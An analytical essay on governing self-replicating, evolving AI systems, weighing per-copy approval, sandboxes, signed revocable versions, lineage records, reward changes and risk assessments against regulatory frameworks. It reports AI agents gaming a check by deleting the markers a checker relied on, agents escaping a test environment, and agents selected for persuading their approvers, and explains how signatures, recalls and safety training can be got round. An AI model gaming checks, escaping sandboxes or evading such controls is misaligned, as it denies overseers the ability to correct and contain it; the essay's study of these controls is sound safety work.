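In April 2026, two journals published seemingly opposite advice within a week. On the 14th, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommended a population of diverse agents with no central controller. On the 20th, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry called for complete, centralised human control over how AI systems reproduce.

### Variety without free reproduction

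The two demands conflict less than they seem to, because a population can be varied without its members being free to reproduce. A botanical garden has thousands of species, and its gardeners decide which ones to propagate. *Embodied artificial evolution* (2012), which is about evolving physical systems such as robots, describes letting individuals decide when and with whom to mate as more natural but not strictly necessary. The benefit of separate niches in the digital soup of Cicala's group didn't depend on self-replication either.

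Zenil's group would therefore lose little by accepting controls on copying, since its plan needs several different agents but doesn't need them to reproduce. Brin already restricts copying. Ridley would lose much more, because in nature a species usually holds a rival in check by multiplying at the rival's expense. If people decide how many copies of each system run, the balance is kept by people rather than by the systems.

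Centralised control can also reduce variety. If one office approves every new kind of system, its mistakes affect the whole ecosystem, and it may refuse the unfamiliar designs that would add the most variety. Several independent offices would preserve more variety, but a developer refused by one could apply to the next. Suppose there are five offices whose errors are independent. If each wrongly approves a dangerous replicator 2% of the time, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will approve it. Requiring all five to agree makes this mistake very unlikely, but if each also refuses 10% of harmless designs, together they refuse 41%. One compromise is to set a single strict rule about who may start a copy and let developers decide everything else about their systems.

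### Permission for each copy

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human approval whenever an AI system would deploy or host itself, according to The Brighter Side of News. People would then decide which systems reproduce, so a system could no longer spread just by being good at spreading.

*Robot Evolution* proposed a similar control for robots in 2021. A reproduction centre would build all the offspring, limit how many it makes per day, test them before release and have a switch that stops the process. This suits robots because they need printers and assembly machines to reproduce. Software can reproduce on any computer with enough memory, so the nearest equivalent is control over processors and cloud accounts. The same paper suggests controlling the supply of some ingredient that robots need to function. Advanced processors are such an ingredient for large models, but small models can run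 without them.

The number of requests is another difficulty. Suppose a million agents each ask to start one copy a day. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each request gets through 96 in an eight-hour day, so a million requests would take more than 10,000 reviewers. Operators would probably hand the reviews to another AI system, which would make human approval a formality.

A cap on the total number of copies is easier to enforce and would stop a population from using up electricity or processors, but it wouldn't stop evolution. Tierra's memory was nearly always full, and parasites evolved anyway, because programs that copied themselves faster displaced the others. Approval also fails if the agents can influence the people who give it, since selection then favours the most persuasive agents.

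### Isolated test environments

A sandbox blocks access to outside resources. Evolution can continue inside, but the experimenters set the conditions and can delete everything at the end. The sandbox fails if the systems escape, as OpenAI's agents did from their test environment in July 2026.

A sandbox can also be too bare to reveal a problem. Lehman (2019) points out in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that the simulated worlds in which researchers evolve robots usually contain only walls and a few objects needed for the task. A robot can't damage anything important there, so one that scores well might still knock over a vase in a real office. Developers can make the tests more informative by adding more of the outside world to the sandbox, such as web pages, payment systems and other agents, but every real connection is also a possible way out.

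### Signed and revocable versions

Rana and Singh want developers to attach a cryptographic signature to each approved version of an agent. Computers would refuse to run a version that lacked a signature or that the developer had withdrawn. The scheme limits variation, because an agent that rewrites its own signed instructions no longer matches its signature. It also lets people end a harmful line of agents quickly.

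Signatures protect only the computers that check them, and a hijacked television box probably wouldn't check them. Browsers check the signed certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but they have often accepted a certificate when they couldn't reach the service that lists withdrawn ones. An attacker who blocked that service could keep using a withdrawn certificate. Thieves can also steal signing keys. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

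### Records of descent

When developers find a flaw in one system, a record of descent lets them trace the systems that inherited it and withdraw them. The record does not remove any of the conditions for evolution. Rana and Singh would require lineage records only from developers of high-impact agents. These records would cover prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings.

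Small gaps in the ancestry records can make a recall miss many systems. Suppose each version produces three new ones a month. After six months, the newest generation has 3⁶ = 729 members. If 5% of the links between parent and offspring are missing, and a recall can't trace descendants past a missing link, it reaches 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of that generation and misses about 190 systems.

Horizontal transfer makes the records harder to keep, because one agent may have notes from ten others and weights from three. Developers can often detect an undeclared fine-tune or merge by comparing weights, but they have much more trouble showing that a model was trained on another model's answers.

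### Changes to what is rewarded

Developers can change the direction of evolution while leaving the conditions for it in place. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would routinely test systems for deception so that, if the tests work, deceptive variants do worse and selection favours honesty.

Evolution optimises the reward people wrote, which may differ from the one they wanted. One of Lehman's examples is a cleaning robot that earns a point for each mess it cleans up, and so learns to make messes. In another, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s and rewarded them for moving forward, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, they evolved tall, rigid bodies that moved forward by falling over. People could judge the candidates directly instead of writing a formula, but Lehman notes that this is monotonous and tiring, so researchers train a model to predict human judgements. Selection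 can then favour candidates that the model wrongly rates highly.

### An assessment for lineages

Rana and Singh's July 2026 letter to PNAS proposes an evolvability risk assessment, meant to help regulators decide when controls like these are necessary. The assessment covers five properties of a deployed system, and the table applies them to two invented cases. In one, a laboratory program writes 50 versions of a prompt for sorting emails, scores them on a fixed set of messages and rewrites the best five. In the other, agents sell their services on an open market, keep their memories and spend their earnings on new instances.

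| Property | Prompt optimiser | Agent market |
|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances by itself | No, the laboratory's program makes the copies | Yes, when an agent can pay for them |
| Passes on changes | Prompts | Prompts, memories and tools |
| Produces variation | A model rewrites prompts | Agents rewrite themselves and buy tools from each other |
| Faces selection | Scores on a fixed test | Income, customers and survival |
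| Has access to an environment | None outside the laboratory | Browsers, payments and cloud computers |

The optimiser has inheritance, variation and selection, but its prompts can't copy themselves or reach anything outside, so an ordinary security review should be enough. The market has all five properties, so it could produce lineages that no one chose. Rana and Singh's release conditions would change it a great deal. Agents could not acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. They would run in sandboxes, and independent logs would record their riskier actions. Developers would have to show, in tests planned beforehand, that they could shut the agents down even in unfamiliar conditions.

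Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their letter gives prohibitions instead of numbers, and no rule for combining the five properties. Counting the properties would be misleading, because a system that has four of them but cannot reproduce is safer than one that has all five weakly and leaves more than one successor per copy. The number of successors per copy would be a useful threshold if testers could measure it.

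The property of creating instances also needs a narrower definition. Ordinary cloud software automatically starts extra copies when demand rises, but these copies are identical and disappear when demand falls, so no changes accumulate. A regulator could let agents start temporary copies of an approved version and require permission only for new versions. If the million agents produced 200 new versions a day, 25 people working eight-hour days could spend an hour reviewing each one. Selection among approved versions would continue, because some would attract more customers than others, but no new version could spread before a person had examined it.

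Assessing systems separately can also miss a loop that runs through several of them. For example, the laboratory could sell its winning prompts to agents on the market and use the agents' earnings as its new test. The laboratory would then produce the variation while the market did the selection, so each might pass an assessment that the whole loop would fail. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* makes a similar criticism of the EU's AI Act, comparing it to bank regulation before the financial crisis, when supervisors examined individual banks but not the financial system.

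### Control and creativity

Stricter control may also make a system less inventive. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) examined this problem for open-ended search, meaning any process designed to keep innovating. As far as they knew, they were the first to study how such processes relate to AI safety, though Lehman had written about safety in evolutionary computing more generally a year earlier.

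Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designers want, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. A developer who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy, so the reward is close to the goal. But a researcher who hopes that a simulated world will produce intelligence may reward only survival and reproduction. This reward is a guess about which conditions lead to intelligence, and the agents may acquire desires that match neither the reward nor the researcher's hopes. They compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy rather than designs a product.

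Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction through desires such as hunger and lust, which people now satisfy while using contraception. Ecoffet and colleagues think this departure made possible much of what we value, including justice and art, so it might be desirable for artificial agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. But the example should worry a developer, because if someone had designed evolution to produce as many descendants as possible, contraception would count as a failure. Agents that outgrow their incentives might choose goals we admire, but they might also choose goals that exclude humans.

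The evidence cited on whether people can steer evolution is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great damage without controlling the pests they were meant to eat. The fox breeders chose the parents of each generation, while the bees and toads bred freely in the wild. Three cases are weak evidence, but they fit the view that controlling copying matters more than predicting what evolution will produce.

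Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and mostly suggest experiments. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, split it into several identical copies, give each copy different random numbers, and measure how far the copies diverge. Another would use the MAP-Elites grid to test whether a search can stay creative while avoiding dangerous inventions. The algorithm would have to find good solutions for certain cells without ever finding a high-scoring one for a set of forbidden cells. But an algorithm often can't tell which cell a program belongs in until it has run the program.

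*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that open-ended AI poses neglected risks to alignment and control. Zhang, Hu and colleagues encountered one such risk in the Darwin Gödel Machine. They asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and a checking program used special markers in the agents' records to detect such claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. The researchers could trace the change because the archive kept every agent's ancestry and code. These records made the search easier to supervise without making it less inventive.

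### What rules and companies require

The main rules that mention self-replication call for companies to assess it, but do not ban it. The AI Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves among the possible sources of systemic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter for the most advanced models. It classes self-replication as a dangerous capability and a possible cause of loss of control, which is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Signatories are also supposed to consider how a model interacts with other AI systems, which partly answers Social Europe's complaint. But the code is voluntary, Meta declined to sign it, and companies propose their own limits on acceptable risk.

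A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, went further at a dialogue in Beijing in March 2024. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line has no legal force. It is strict because it covers what a system can do, even if the system never does it. Read literally, it would rule out a coding agent that can install an open model like itself on a second computer, as the Fudan group's agents did.

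AI companies gave replication a smaller place in their safety frameworks. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, early signs that a model could replicate on its own would trigger stricter safeguards. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a threshold for automating AI research and a checkpoint for general autonomy. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had a threshold for models that could rent hardware and run more copies of themselves, but the February 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists autonomous replication as a research category, so the company studies the risk without tying fixed safeguards to it.

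This change is defensible because a large model that can automate AI research may be more dangerous than one that can only copy itself. But it leaves a gap for small models. If Zhou and Freeman are right, a model that fits on household devices may soon be able to replicate and spread while remaining far too weak at AI research to reach the research threshold.

Müller and colleagues compare the present to the time before COVID-19. They argue that people already knew every plausible route by which a new animal disease could reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. The comparison supports acting early but is little help in deciding which rules would work.

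### Variety that people can still withdraw

Restricting copies does not produce different systems, so supporters of an ecosystem need other policies for that. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam defends the broadest version of the proposal. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He thinks competition between several companies with closed models is much safer than a single dominant laboratory, and that open models add protection. Wide access also helps people who defend websites and infrastructure find weaknesses in their own systems, and he wants developers to have their AIs check one another.

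Competition policy can keep more companies in the market without anyone having to release model weights. Authorities can block mergers, examine investments by large cloud companies in AI developers, and make it easier for customers to switch providers. For example, the EU's Data Act bans cloud providers from charging customers for switching, starting in January 2027. These measures don't guarantee that the companies' models will fail at different times.

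Large customers can do more to avoid depending on one AI supplier. European financial firms already have to consider whether they rely too heavily on one technology supplier, and to plan how they would leave suppliers that support critical functions. A hospital or bank could use two AI suppliers and test how often both fail on the same cases. It would have to pay for both and keep staff able to switch between them, and the second supplier is useful only if it doesn't resell the first one's model. Using two suppliers protects the customer without giving any agent the power to reproduce.

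Open models add variety more cheaply, but nobody can recall released weights. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can withdraw the model the same day, unless someone has stolen the weights. After an open release, the developer can only publish a warning and a better version. Safeguards trained into the model don't solve this, because users can remove them. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

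In its 2024 report on open weights, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government monitor the risks instead of restricting releases, because it lacked evidence to justify restrictions. That was reasonable for models that could not spread by themselves. The case for restrictions is stronger once a model can, because one bad release might start a population that no one can withdraw. Naam says he would reconsider his preference for plural AI if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His test is clear, but the evidence might arrive only after someone had released the weights.

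Developers and governments can get some of the variety and still be able to recall models. Developers can let outsiders fine-tune a hosted model and can release weights in stages, after testing whether the model can replicate. Governments can pay independent groups to train models from scratch, as Switzerland did with Apertus, a public model released in 2025, and could keep the weights of riskier models on supervised computers. Each option gives someone the power to refuse access, which is what Naam objects to. A government could reduce that power by spreading it among several hosts, but then all of them would have to act to withdraw a model.
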